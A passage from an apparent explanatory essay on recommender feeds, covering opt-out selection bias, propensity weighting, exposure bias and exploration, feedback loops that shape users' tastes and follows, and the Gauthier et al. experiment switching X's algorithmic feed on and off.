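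They propose testing the algorithms directly with simulated users. One test could show whether a platform keeps profiling people who opt out. Researchers would create two sets of identical accounts and turn off personalisation on all of them. One set would watch only cooking videos and the other only football. After a few weeks, the researchers would turn personalisation on and look at the first feed each account received. If the cooking accounts got more cooking videos than the football accounts did, the platform must have kept using what they watched while the setting was off.

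The test would not show whether the platform had also trained its shared model on those views, because a few dozen accounts among hundreds of millions would have no detectable effect on the model. Only someone with access to the training data could check.

### When opted-out users leave the training data

If a platform goes beyond the EDPB's rule and also excludes opted-out users from training, it protects their data but may introduce selection bias. This bias occurs when the way people enter a dataset makes them systematically unrepresentative of the people one wants to learn about.

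*Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) describes a related problem with ratings. Users choose which items to rate, so their ratings are not a representative sample. One survey compared ratings of randomly selected items with ratings of items that users had picked. It found that people tended to rate things they liked, and were more likely to rate those they found particularly good or bad. An opt-out leaves out much more than unrated items, because nothing that person does appears in the data.

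In an invented example, a service has two groups of 5,000 users each. An item is liked by 60% of group A and 20% of group B, so 40% of all users like it. Group A is much more willing to opt in to personalisation.

| | Group A | Group B | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Users who opt in | 4,000 (80%) | 1,500 (30%) | 5,500 |
| Opted-in users who like the item | 2,400 | 300 | 2,700 (49.1%) |
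| Users who opt out | 1,000 | 3,500 | 4,500 |
| Opted-out users who like the item | 600 | 700 | 1,300 (28.9%) |

A model that learns only from opted-in users would estimate the item's appeal at 49.1%. Collecting data from more users in the same proportions, even a million, would not change that estimate.

The standard correction is to give more weight to people from groups that are less likely to opt in. Each person counts as 1 divided by their group's opt-in rate:

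$$\hat{r} = \frac{\sum_i y_i / p_i}{\sum_i 1 / p_i}$$

The sum covers everyone who opted in, $y_i$ is 1 if person $i$ likes the item and 0 if not, and $p_i$ is the opt-in rate in that person's group. Each opted-in member of group A counts as $1/0.8 = 1.25$ people, and each opted-in member of group B counts as $1/0.3 \approx 3.33$. The 2,400 likes in group A become 3,000 and the 300 in group B become 1,000. The total is 4,000 out of 10,000, which is the correct 40%. Researchers call this method propensity scoring, and Chen and colleagues list it among the main remedies for selection bias.

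However, 40% is the right answer for all users together, and a feed of popular items mostly serves the people who have opted out. Only 28.9% of them like this item. Suppose there is a second item that appeals to 25% of group A and 45% of group B:

| How the platform estimates popularity | First item | Second item |
|---|---|---|
| Opted-in users, unweighted | 49.1% | 30.5% |
| Opted-in users, weighted to match all users | 40% | 35% |
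| Opted-in users, weighted to match opted-out users | 28.9% | 40.6% |

The usual correction still ranks the first item on top, although the opted-out users who will see the feed prefer the second. To represent those users, the platform should weight each opted-in person by $(1-p_i)/p_i$, where $p_i$ is that person's probability of opting in. This weight is 0.25 for group A and about 2.33 for group B. Without it, the platform may rank opted-out users' feed by other people's preferences.

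A simpler solution may be for the platform to count how often people play each video on the non-profiled feed without linking those plays to anyone's account. The totals would come from the right audience and would not require a profile. The platform would still be using opted-out people's behaviour, so it should tell them, but this seems compatible with a rule against collecting data to profile them.

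### When the correction fails

Weighting assumes that within each group, people who opt in have the same tastes as people who opt out. This assumption fails if the decision to opt out depends on something the platform has not recorded. For example, users who are tired of angry political posts may be more likely to leave the personalised feed, and the platform cannot identify them from their age, region and language.

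The effect can be large. Suppose the groups have the same opt-in rates as before, but people who like the first item are more willing to opt in than people who don't.

| | Opt-in rate among those who like it | Opt-in rate among those who don't | Overall opt-in rate | Opted-in users who like it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 65% | 80% | 67.5% |
| Group B | 50% | 25% | 30% | 33.3% |

The unweighted estimate is now 58.2%. Weighting by group reduces it to 50.4%, still more than ten points above the true 40%. The platform could not detect this error from the opted-in users' data, which doesn't show how the other users differ. It would need information about people who opted out, for instance from a survey of a random sample of all its users.

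Weighting also becomes unreliable when very few people in a group opt in. If only ten of the 5,000 people in group B opted in, each would count as 500 people, and one extra like would raise the estimate for the whole service by five percentage points. If nobody in the group opted in, there would be no one to weight, so the platform could only guess that group B resembles some other group or leave it out of the estimate.

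### How an opt-in default would change the training data

The default affects how many people contribute data. In the earlier example, 76% of users had the personalised feed when it was the default and 40% when it was not. If the model trained only on data from those users, making the feed opt-in would cut the number of contributors by nearly half.

Losing data from half the viewers of a popular video would hardly matter. With a million viewers, the margin of error on the share who liked the video is at most about 0.1 percentage points, and halving the sample leaves it below 0.2. For a video with 50 viewers, the margin would grow from about 14 points to about 19. An opt-in default would therefore make it harder for a ranking model to judge new and niche material, where a recommender system is arguably most useful.

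The mix of people could change as well, and this may matter more. If an opt-in default halved the opt-in rate in both groups, to 40% and 15%, the unweighted estimate for the first item would stay at 49.1%. But group A might fall only to 60%, because its members want the personalised feed, while group B fell to 5%, because most of its members had never changed the setting. The estimate would then rise to 56.9%, and each remaining member of group B would need a weight of 20 instead of about three. Nobody seems to have published data on which pattern is more realistic.

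A less varied dataset does not always make recommendations worse for the users who stay. In *Less Can Be More*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2023) divided 6,724 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, into optimists and pessimists, counting as pessimists those who gave three stars or fewer in more than 30% of their ratings. With a method that recommends films by finding users with similar ratings, the share of good recommendations among the pessimists' top eight rose from 27% to 32% when the model learned only from other pessimists. The optimists' results barely changed.

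The second method learns common dimensions of taste from all users. With it, most groups did slightly worse when the researchers trained a separate model for each group. X represents users and posts as lists of numbers, which is closer to this second method, so opted-in users might lose a little accuracy on average when others leave the training data. The 1,500 opted-in members of group B would probably lose the most, because most of the people whose behaviour best predicts theirs have left the data.

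### Predicting people from other people's data

A ranking model can still predict the preferences of users who opt out of its training data. It learns general patterns from the remaining users, such as what followers of a certain football club tend to watch, and can apply them to anyone for whom it has the relevant data.

In the example with 4,500 opted-out users, suppose the platform knows from opted-in users that 50% of group A and 5% of group B follow a certain club, and that 60% of group A and 20% of group B watch videos after midnight. For simplicity, assume that within each group these two behaviours are unrelated to each other and to liking the item.

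| What the platform knows about an opted-out user | Matching users in group A | Matching users in group B | Predicted chance of liking the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 1,000 | 3,500 | 28.9% |
| Follows the club | 500 | 175 | 49.6% |
| Follows the club and watches after midnight | 300 | 35 | 55.8% |

Two facts about the user move the prediction most of the way to the 60% typical of group A, although the model has never learned from this user's behaviour. The platform needs some facts of this kind, such as whom the user follows, to run the service.

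Companies openly say that they use one person's data to personalise what others see. YouTube explains that its system compares a user's viewing habits with those of similar people, and Meta tells users who choose free access with ads that it will use their information to personalise ads "for you and others". Even if a person withholds their own data, companies can still infer things about them from other people's data.

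Their protection therefore depends on a limit on what the platform can use to select their feed. A non-profiled feed could not use the football club to predict what the person would like, but the platform might still make the same prediction for another purpose, such as choosing ads, unless a separate rule or setting prevents it.

Like the weighting method, these predictions rely on football fans who opted out being similar to those who opted in, so they may be wrong about people who opted out because their tastes are unusual.

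### Letting people choose which data to share

Most settings let people share either everything or nothing, and don't tell them what they would gain by sharing. *Participatory Personalization in Classification* (Joren, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) presents an alternative for medical predictions, such as whether a patient has a particular illness. People decide which personal attributes the model may use, and the system shows them in advance how much more accurate their prediction is likely to become.

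Such a system has to meet two conditions. People who share an attribute should get more accurate predictions on average than if they had withheld it, and people who share nothing should do at least as well as they would with a generic model that uses no personal attributes. If $R_g$ is the expected error for group $g$, then

$$R_g(\text{share}) < R_g(\text{withhold}) \le R_g(\text{generic model})$$

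Ordinary personalisation can fail the first condition, even when it reduces errors overall. Joren and colleagues illustrate this with 101 people in four groups:

| Group | People | Errors with the generic model | Errors with the personalised model | Errors if each group uses the better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older women | 24 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Younger women | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Older men | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
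| Younger men | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 101 | 50 | 24 | 0 |

Personalisation cuts the total number of errors from 50 to 24, but all 24 affect older women, who would have had none without it. Younger men give up their age and sex for no benefit. If both groups could opt out, the errors would fall to zero and the system would collect less data.

The example also shows why a platform should not respond to an opt-out by guessing what the person withheld. If it correctly guessed that someone was an older woman and applied the personalised model anyway, she would get the wrong prediction again. A wrong guess could be even worse for other people. Joren and colleagues reject guessing, otherwise the easiest way to handle missing data, because it breaks the guarantee to people who opt out.

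In more flexible versions, people can share some attributes and withhold others. In one version, the system requests attributes one at a time, shows how much each is expected to improve the prediction, and leaves out any that would not improve it. People can then weigh the improvement against their reluctance to share. Someone might share their age for a large improvement but refuse to reveal their HIV status for a 0.2% improvement.

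A feed's settings page could similarly offer chosen topics, followed accounts and watch time as separate sources of data, each with an estimate of how much it helps people like the user. The platform could measure these gains by switching each source off for a random sample of consenting users, much as Alibaba did for all personal data at once.

Gains in accuracy would be harder to measure for feeds than for medical predictions, though. A doctor can eventually find out whether a patient was ill, whereas a platform that measures accuracy by clicks could report a gain from showing people more of what they regret watching. Joren and colleagues assume that people prefer more accurate predictions, and give content recommendation as an example. That assumption seems too generous if the predictions are about engagement. A platform could avoid the problem by reporting gains in explicit signals, such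 as how much less often people press "Not interested" when it uses their watch time.

Feeds also draw on far more signals than the method for finding the best sequence of questions can handle, which is about eight attributes unless designers restrict the order. Platforms would have to combine the signals into a few tiers. They would also need enough volunteers in each group to estimate the gain, so they could not get a reliable figure for a group in which few people opt in.

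Participation in this design also begins only when the model makes a prediction. Engineers must already have trained the model on data that includes the attributes in question, so some people must have shared them before anyone can learn whether sharing is worthwhile. A complete system would ask separately for permission to train on a person's data and to use it to personalise their feed. Some people might well agree to help improve the service for others while preferring an unpersonalised feed themselves.

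### What a reset or deletion removes

People who change their minds about data they have already shared can often reset their feed or delete their history. For example, a user who has watched 200 cooking videos might do this to stop seeing more of them. What these controls remove may vary.

| What the platform holds | In the example | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored history | A list of the 200 videos | Delete the records |
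| Learned representation of the user | Numbers that place the user close to other cooking fans | Clear the numbers or recalculate them without the records |
| Influence on shared model weights | A slightly stronger association, for everyone, between knife reviews and bread recipes | Retrain the model without the records |

TikTok's "refresh" button seems to affect mainly the representation of the user. Social Media Today describes it as resetting the algorithm's estimate of a user's interests, but an expert quoted by the Mozilla Foundation says that it doesn't delete any data about the user from TikTok's servers. In principle, TikTok could therefore recalculate the old representation from the data it kept. The button may help someone who is bored with their feed, but it does little for someone who wants TikTok to hold less data about them.

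YouTube lets users delete their history and promises not to base future recommendations on the videos they remove. To keep that promise, it would have to correct any representation it had learned from those videos, but it doesn't explain how it does this or how long it takes. It also doesn't say on its help pages whether deletion affects the shared model.

Clearing watch history leaves other signals in place. Users have to remove their likes separately, and "Not interested" feedback is on another page, under "Other Google activity". Someone who wants a fresh start might delete that feedback too, and then find that channels they had rejected are back in their recommendations. It would be better to let people erase what the platform inferred about them while keeping the feedback they gave deliberately.

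A user's influence on shared weights is the hardest to remove, because training blends each person's data with everyone else's, but it is usually tiny. If one of the 2,700 opted-in users who liked the item in the earlier example opted out, the estimate would move from 49.09% to 49.08%. The influence is larger for rare items. If two out of three viewers liked an obscure video and one of those two opted out, the estimate would drop from 67% to 50%.

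Platforms are unlikely to retrain a large model every time a user deletes their data. They could instead leave the deleted records out of the next scheduled training run. This removes the user's influence if engineers train the model from scratch, but if they only update the existing model with newer data, the influence fades gradually and may never disappear entirely.

For most people, the representation and the stored history matter much more than the shared weights because they personalise the next feed. But even if a user managed to remove their data from all three and kept the personalised feed, the model could soon place them among similar people again, after they had followed a football club and watched a few videos past midnight.

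## How feedback loops shape behaviour and outlast a change of feed

Switching to a following-only feed stops recommendations in that feed, but earlier recommendations may have effects that outlast the switch. People often call all of these effects "the feedback loop", but they arise in different ways and can last for different lengths of time.

| What recommendations change | Example | What remains after a switch to a following-only feed |
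|---|---|---|
| The system's data about the user | It rarely shows gardening videos, so it never records that the user would enjoy them | The gap in the data, which matters again if the user switches back |
| The user's tastes | After months of football clips, the user has come to like football | The new taste, for as long as it lasts |
| The user's lasting choices | The user follows a commentator they found through a recommended post | The commentator's posts, until the user unfollows them |

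### Learning only from what the system showed

*A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) defines exposure bias as occurring when a model's earlier recommendations affect what users do, and therefore the data that later models learn from. Unlike selection bias from opt-outs, which leaves some people out of the data, exposure bias can distort the data even if everyone takes part.

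Suppose a user likes chess and gardening equally and clicks on half the videos they see about each. The platform happens to show them far more chess videos.

| Topic (invented example) | Times shown | Clicks | Clicks per showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 90 | 45 | 50% |
| Gardening | 10 | 5 | 50% |

Chess gets nine times as many clicks as gardening, but only because it was shown nine times as often. If the platform shares out the next 100 places in proportion to clicks, chess gets 90 of them again, and the accidental imbalance never corrects itself. If the platform gives every place to the topic with the most clicks, gardening is no longer shown, and later clicks cannot reveal that users were just as likely to click on it.

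Real ranking models are less crude than this. They usually predict how likely a user is to respond to an item once it appears, which already amounts to dividing by exposure. The bias can still arise in other ways. *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened at Pinterest, where people save images to themed boards. The models relied heavily on an item's past engagement because it predicts future engagement well, and they tended to underestimate new items and overestimate old ones. One method for selecting candidates also favoured older items, because it followed links between boards, and people had already saved those items to many boards.

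Dividing clicks by exposure also doesn't account for what else was on the screen. A gardening video that always appears beside a viral clip will probably get fewer clicks than the same video beside something dull.

Zhu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of Popularity Bias*, tried to measure how much the feedback loop contributes to popularity bias. They simulated 1,000 film-site users with known tastes, gave each visitor 20 recommendations, and retrained the model after every 50 visits. They measured bias by whether popular films got more clicks than the number of people who would like them could justify. This bias grew much faster when the model trained on clicks on its own recommendations than when it trained only on clicks on random ones. Part of the gap may be due to the amount of data, because the model that used random recommendations had far less, and the study also found that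 adding data to a sparse dataset can increase the bias.

### Exposure weighting and its costs

One remedy is to give more weight to clicks on items that the system was unlikely to show. In a simplified form of the formula in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025), the estimated appeal of a topic is

$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \frac{c_i}{b_i}$$

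Here $n$ is the number of places in the feed, $c_i$ is 1 if the user clicked on a video about this topic in place $i$ and 0 if not, and $b_i$ is the probability that the system would show the topic there. This is the same method that corrects for unequal opt-in rates, but it uses the probability of showing an item instead of the probability that a person opts in. Each chess click counts as $1/0.9 \approx 1.11$ clicks and each gardening click as $1/0.1 = 10$. Both topics then have an estimated appeal of 50%.

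As with low opt-in rates, large weights make the estimate unreliable. One more click on gardening would raise its estimate from 50% to 60%, while one more click on chess would raise its estimate only to about 51%.

The platform also has to know the probabilities. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the method depends heavily on their accuracy and that setting them well is still a major challenge. If the platform thought it had shown gardening 20% of the time when the true figure was 10%, it would estimate the topic's appeal at 25%. Capping the weights is a common way to steady the estimates, but it brings back some of the bias. With a cap of 5, the gardening estimate would again be 25%.

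Weighting also cannot help with a topic that the system never shows.

### Exploration and who pays for it

A system has to show items it seldom shows in order to learn about them. *Competing Bandits* (2020) describes exploration as making choices that may be worse to gain new information. The simplest kind is random. If the platform filled 10 of every 100 places by tossing a coin between chess and gardening, gardening would get about five of those places, whatever the model predicted.

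On a site with millions of videos, most randomly chosen videos are bad recommendations. For example, if a user clicks on 50% of well-chosen videos and 5% of random ones, filling a tenth of the feed with random videos would reduce clicks from 50 to 45.5 per 100 videos shown, a fall of 9%.

Exploration is less wasteful when the system targets what a user will probably like. *PIE* (Mahajan, Qu and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Facebook Watch, Meta's video service. The system looked for creators the user had never engaged with who were similar to those they had engaged with. It then gave more exposure to creators who seemed promising or whose appeal to the user was still uncertain. These exploratory videos made up about 6% of what users saw. The researchers varied whether people saw the videos and whether the ranking model learned from the responses.

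| Change in engagement over four weeks | Model doesn't learn from exploration | Model learns from exploration |
|---|---|---|
| User sees no exploratory videos | Baseline | +0.28% |
| User sees exploratory videos | −0.53% | No significant change |

Exploration left the people who saw the extra videos slightly worse off, but the data slightly improved recommendations for people who didn't see them. A user who opted out of exploration could therefore benefit from data generated by those who didn't opt out. People who saw the extra videos and had a model that learned from the data formed 3.5% more strong connections with creators, which Mahajan and colleagues defined as repeated engagement with the same creator.

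An ordinary experiment can miss much of the benefit of exploration, because a good video that the system discovers among the treated users soon reaches the control group too. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, avoided this on a large short-video service by dividing the videos as well as the users between the two groups. In the exploring group, the system reserved some places for new or little-watched videos. The number of videos that then attracted more than 10,000 positive interactions within three months, without further help, rose by 48%.

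Pinterest uses a bonus that shrinks as the system learns about an item:

$$\text{bonus} = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{1 + \beta \times \text{impressions}}}$$

An impression is one showing of the item, $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus, and $\beta$ sets how fast it fades. With invented values of $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$, an item that nobody has seen gets a bonus of 0.1, and one with 99 impressions gets 0.01. Gudmundsson and colleagues added such bonuses because reweighting the existing data was not enough when the system had hardly shown new items. Together with other changes since 2024, the bonuses helped raise impressions of new content by 350%. The number of content providers with a substantial share of engagement nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025.

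Exploration doesn't always reduce engagement, even at first. In a live test on a short-video service with about 100 million users, *NEXT* (2026) used a model that analyses the videos themselves to suggest what might follow. Watch time rose by 0.53%, and people saw 0.51% more distinct videos.

Platforms may still explore less than users would want. A service that shows worse videos this month to learn something for next year may lose users to a rival and then have less data to learn from. Companies also judge exploration mostly by engagement, so they have less reason to look for interests that a user would value but spend little time on.

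### How a week of sleep reminders increased late-night viewing

A platform can also explore by accident. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video services meant to help people go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly reminders, mostly under 30 seconds long, that it was time to sleep.

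From 29 April to 6 May 2022, between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos for a random 10% of users. The boost did not guarantee a reminder, and it ended for each user once they received one. Luo and colleagues followed 100,000 of these users and 100,000 from the control group for about two months.

| Change compared with the control group | Campaign week | Afterwards |
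|---|---|---|
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | +3.6% to +6.9% through week 8 |
| Total app use | +2.18% | +0.8% to +1.0% in weeks 1 to 6, then no clear effect |

These averages cover the whole treatment group, but only 18.5% of it received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. If the reminders caused the entire difference, late-night use rose by about 93% among people who received a reminder only because of the boost. That is a surprisingly large effect for one short clip in a feed of roughly 400 videos a day, so the exact size needs replication.

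Luo and colleagues think the system had been showing some users fewer celebrity videos than they would have watched. It received little feedback that could correct this, because people could not respond to videos they never saw. When the campaign showed them one, they responded, and the system adjusted its later recommendations.

The alternative is that the campaign changed the users, perhaps by working as an advertisement for celebrity videos. To separate these explanations, Luo and colleagues split viewing into two parts:

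$$\text{videos played} = \text{videos recommended} \times \text{share of recommendations played}$$

Both the system's recommendations and people's responses to them changed. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games took up a 3.9% larger share of treated users' recommendations than of the control group's, while books took up a 2.4% smaller share. The categories that gained most tended to be those that celebrity fans had already been seeing before the campaign. Treated users also played a larger share of what the system recommended, but this increase was spread across categories with no clear link to celebrities, whereas an advertisement for celebrity videos should have mainly affected related videos. If treated users had simply become fonder of the app, they might also have watched more live streams, which lie outside the short-video recommender, but they did not.

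This makes a changed system the more likely explanation but doesn't prove it. The researchers inferred the model's adjustment from the feed rather than observing it directly, and a recommender that follows its users would also change the feed if their tastes had changed. Treated users were also watching more at night, and if people generally watch more games at night, the share of games could rise without the system inferring anything new about an individual. Celebrity videos themselves gained only 0.6% in share after the campaign, much less than games, which counts slightly against a changed system as the explanation.

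The platform could run a cleaner test by preventing the model from learning from the campaign for a random half of the treated users. If their late-night viewing stayed high, the users must have changed, but if it returned to normal, the model's learning was responsible for the lasting increase.

People who change a setting risk lasting effects from a temporary feed. If the platform keeps profiling them while personalisation is off, new interests they reveal during a week of watching popular videos could shape their personalised feed when they switch back.

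### When exposure changes what people like

In the chess and gardening example, the user's tastes stay the same while the data misrepresents them. Recommendations can also change the tastes. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) points out that many recommenders learn users' preferences as if they were fixed, while also influencing those users. In the paper's mathematical model, users' preferences move towards what the system recommends, and a system that explores little can push different users' preferences further apart.

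A simpler invented model shows what decides whether such a change lasts. Let $x_t$ be a person's interest in football after session $t$, on a scale from 0 to 100, $x_0$ their original interest, and $u$ the level of interest that the feed caters to:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + k(u - x_t) + m(x_0 - x_t)$$

Here $k$ is the strength of the feed's pull on a person's interest, and $m$ is the strength of the pull back towards their original taste. Suppose the person's interest starts at 50, the feed caters to an interest of 70, and $k$ is 0.05. If $m$ is zero, their interest reaches about 58 after ten sessions and eventually approaches 70. When they leave the feed, their interest stays at the level it has reached. If $m$ is also 0.05, their interest never rises above 60, and it drifts back to 50 after they leave. Two people could therefore have similar interests after ten sessions, but a year after they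 switch feeds, one could have kept the change while the other has returned to their original taste.

How users respond to recommendations also affects how far their opinions drift. In simulations from *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), a user who kept responding in the same way to a fixed recommendation drifted furthest from their original opinion. A user who responded less and less returned to their original opinion, but also stopped getting any value from the platform.

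These results follow from assumptions about people, so they show what could happen rather than how often it does. The same is true of *SimUSER* (2025), which simulated 50 users with a language model and recommended only action and horror films to them. The simulated users began to rate those genres more highly, particularly after more than 20 pages of recommendations. Real people may do the same, but the model could also be repeating descriptions of people in its training text.

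### Evidence that feeds narrow, and evidence that they don't

The best-known worry about these loops is the filter bubble, in which recommendations gradually narrow to material that suits a person. *PersonaAct* (2026) used simulated people to operate new accounts on the Chinese video service Bilibili. After 800 interactions, the range of recommended content had fallen by 20% for one persona and 40% for another.

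Some narrowing is bound to happen on a new account. The system starts with a broad mixture because it knows nothing about the user, and a feed that stayed that broad would not be personalised. Users' behaviour also contributes. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) reports simulations in which changing users' behaviour sometimes affected the decline in diversity more than replacing the recommendation algorithm did.

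In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated two years of shopping and music listening, starting from real purchase and listening histories and retraining the recommender every month. They varied how often people took recommendations, from never to always. By the end, people who took more recommendations generally spread their choices more evenly than those who took fewer, especially in music. But each person's choices became less even over the two years however often people took recommendations, even if they never did.

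Barlacchi and colleagues interpret this as the loop progressively narrowing what people consume, but the result for simulated people who never took recommendations suggests another explanation. When these people chose for themselves, 40% of their options came from items they had often chosen before and another 40% from generally popular items, so they would tend to repeat themselves even without a recommender. The simulation is better evidence of how recommendations affect a whole market. In the shopping data, several algorithms concentrated purchases on fewer products and made customers more alike.

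Outside simulations, the evidence for filter bubbles is weaker than is often assumed. Gauthier and colleagues cite several studies of Google's search engine and YouTube's algorithm that found little sign of them. Most of these studies looked at political information, so they could miss a feed that shows someone only one topic, such as cars. Search engine users also choose the subject themselves. Still, the studies make it hard to argue that every personalised service confines people to one political viewpoint.

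Studies of individuals may also miss effects on a whole debate. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, fitted a model to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022, then simulated a chronological feed for everyone. In the simulation, users spread their attention over more accounts, and the audiences of different accounts overlapped more. The model cannot show whether anyone's opinions would change. It also assumes that people retweet only accounts they retweeted the month before, so it leaves out how they discover and start following new accounts.

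### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues examined whom people follow. Between July and September 2023, 4,965 active users in the United States completed it, spending an average of seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed. Participants' original feeds split the study into two experiments. Among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, the researchers compared those assigned to the algorithmic feed with those assigned to stay. Among the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed, they compared those assigned to the chronological feed with those assigned to stay.

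Earlier studies, such as the 2020 Meta experiment that found no effect on political attitudes, had mostly tested only what happens when the algorithm is turned off.

| Outcome | Effect of switching the algorithm on | Effect of switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 points | −1.6 points |
| Prioritises issues important to Republicans | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
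| Considers the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Has a less favourable view of Ukraine's president, Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |
| Follows any political activist | +2.3 points | −0.7 points |

Switching the algorithm off had no statistically significant effects, while all the effects of switching it on were significant except the one on following activists, which narrowly missed the usual threshold. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off moved them by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other side.

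The direction of the shift matches what the algorithm showed. Some participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in both their feeds. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts were 3% more common. Posts by political activists were 27% more common, and posts by news organisations were 58% less common.

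Gauthier and colleagues attribute the different effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off to the accounts people follow. The algorithm introduces users to conservative activists, some users follow them, and those users keep following them after the algorithm goes off. People who switched it off kept following much the same kinds of accounts as people who left it on. Following an account is a little like accepting a default, since its posts keep arriving unless the user acts to stop them.

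However, no participant gained these follows during the experiment and then went back to the chronological feed, so the researchers inferred that the follows last by comparing different people. The extension provided more direct evidence because it recorded the chronological feed even for people using the algorithmic one, which shows roughly what they would have seen if they had switched back that day. Among participants who began on the chronological feed, those who switched the algorithm on ended up with 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feed than those who never switched. The two groups' chronological feeds had not differed in this way before the experiment.

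### How much weight the X results can bear

About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. The researchers could check the setting directly for participants with the extension, and 89% of them were on their assigned feed, though people willing to install research software may be unusually cooperative. Participants who ignored their assignment would make the measured effects too small, and correcting for them changed the results little.

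The evidence on follows comes from a fairly small group. Fewer than half of the participants let the researchers see whom they followed, and only 556 of those had begun on the chronological feed. A difference of 3.7 percentage points between two halves of that group is about ten people. The 60% increase in conservative posts is based on even fewer people, since only 599 participants across all groups ran the extension at the end. That increase was 9.0 percentage points, with a wide confidence interval of 2.6 to 15.5.

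The comparison for switching the algorithm off had three times as many people as the one for switching it on, so a lack of data cannot explain the missing effects. Differences between the two groups may explain part of the contrast. People who began on the chronological feed had rejected X's default, and they were slightly older, more often had a degree and more often used X for news. Gauthier and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for such characteristics, but they could not rule out differences they had not measured, such as a stronger wish for control. Many of these users had presumably also seen the algorithmic feed before, so the experiment may have measured a return to it more often than a first encounter.

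A stronger test would start with people on the chronological feed, switch the algorithm on for all of them, and after seven weeks switch it off again for a random half. Researchers could then see which follows and opinions lasted in the same people.

The conservative shift probably generalises less well than the mechanism. It was found on one platform, in one country, less than a year after Elon Musk bought it, and X has changed its ranking many times since. The effects also seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents. By contrast, any service that recommends posts from strangers with a "Follow" button beside them could change whom people follow. The effect would probably be weaker on video services where people watch mostly recommendations and follow few accounts. The Meta result fits this explanation, because Facebook users who switched to a chronological feed kept their existing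 friends and pages. However, it does not show that Facebook's algorithm had influenced them earlier.

### What a following-only feed carries forward

A following-only feed uses no predictions about the user, but earlier predictions may have strongly shaped the list of accounts it draws from. Suppose someone follows 100 accounts, 70 they found themselves and 30 an algorithm recommended. If the 70 each post once a day and the 30 each post three times a day, the recommended accounts supply 90 of the 160 daily posts, or 56% of a newest-first feed.

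Clearing a watch history would not remove these accounts, and neither would a rule against profiling, because the user chose to follow them. Someone who wants a fresh start has to go through the accounts they follow by hand. A platform could make this easier by recording how the user found each account and letting them temporarily hide all those that came from recommendations.

The default feed when a person joins may therefore matter for years. A new user who starts on a personalised feed chooses accounts to follow partly from its suggestions, and still follows them after switching to the following-only feed. If the following-only feed were the default, new users would have to find accounts through friends, searches or links from elsewhere, and might follow different accounts, or very few.

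An experiment in which people switch personalisation off measures only the effects that stop when the recommendations stop. If a platform's algorithm had already changed whom everyone followed, switching it off might change very little, and the company could wrongly conclude that the algorithm had never mattered.

### Why a changed taste is not proof of manipulation

Lankireddy and colleagues give the harmless example of a woman who discovers her new favourite album through a music service. The recommendation changed what she listens to, but few people would say the service manipulated her. Friends, teachers and bookshops also change people's tastes, and a recommender that never did so would be little use to anyone who wanted to discover something new.

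Whether a change in someone's behaviour counts as manipulation depends on how it came about. Hearing an album and liking it is different from seeing betting adverts at the hour when they are hardest to resist, even if both lead to a new habit. The system's design also matters. A model that predicts the next click and assumes tastes are fixed is not rewarded for changing them, though it may do so as a side effect. Some newer recommenders treat tastes as changeable and choose recommendations for their long-term reward. If that reward is engagement, the system may score better by making people easier to engage, even if no engineer intended this. Such a side effect can be harmful whether or not it counts as manipulation.

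Asking users whether they welcome a change in their tastes is a limited test, because they answer after the change has happened. Someone who has come to believe a conspiracy theory may be just as glad of the change as someone who has come to love football. It would help to ask people beforehand what they would like to become more interested in, and to tell them afterwards how the system chose what they saw.

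The political shift on X is a harder case than the album. Participants may have changed their minds because the posts they read persuaded them, which is ordinary in politics. But they probably did not know that the algorithm promoted conservative posts more than liberal ones, and the experiment did not test whether anyone at X intended this. A user could reasonably object to the undisclosed promotion and still stand by their new opinions.

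## Why engagement differs from what users say they want

A recommender system can misjudge what people want even if their tastes never change. When someone stops to read an argument between strangers, the ranking model learns that arguments hold this person's attention, but not whether the person was glad to have read it. Researchers distinguish between revealed preferences, which they infer from what people do, and stated preferences, which people report when asked. A feed ranked by engagement relies on revealed preferences.

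*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host whose guest has just emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves them and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, the host could be more confident that the guest wanted a refill.

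### A model of two selves in one user

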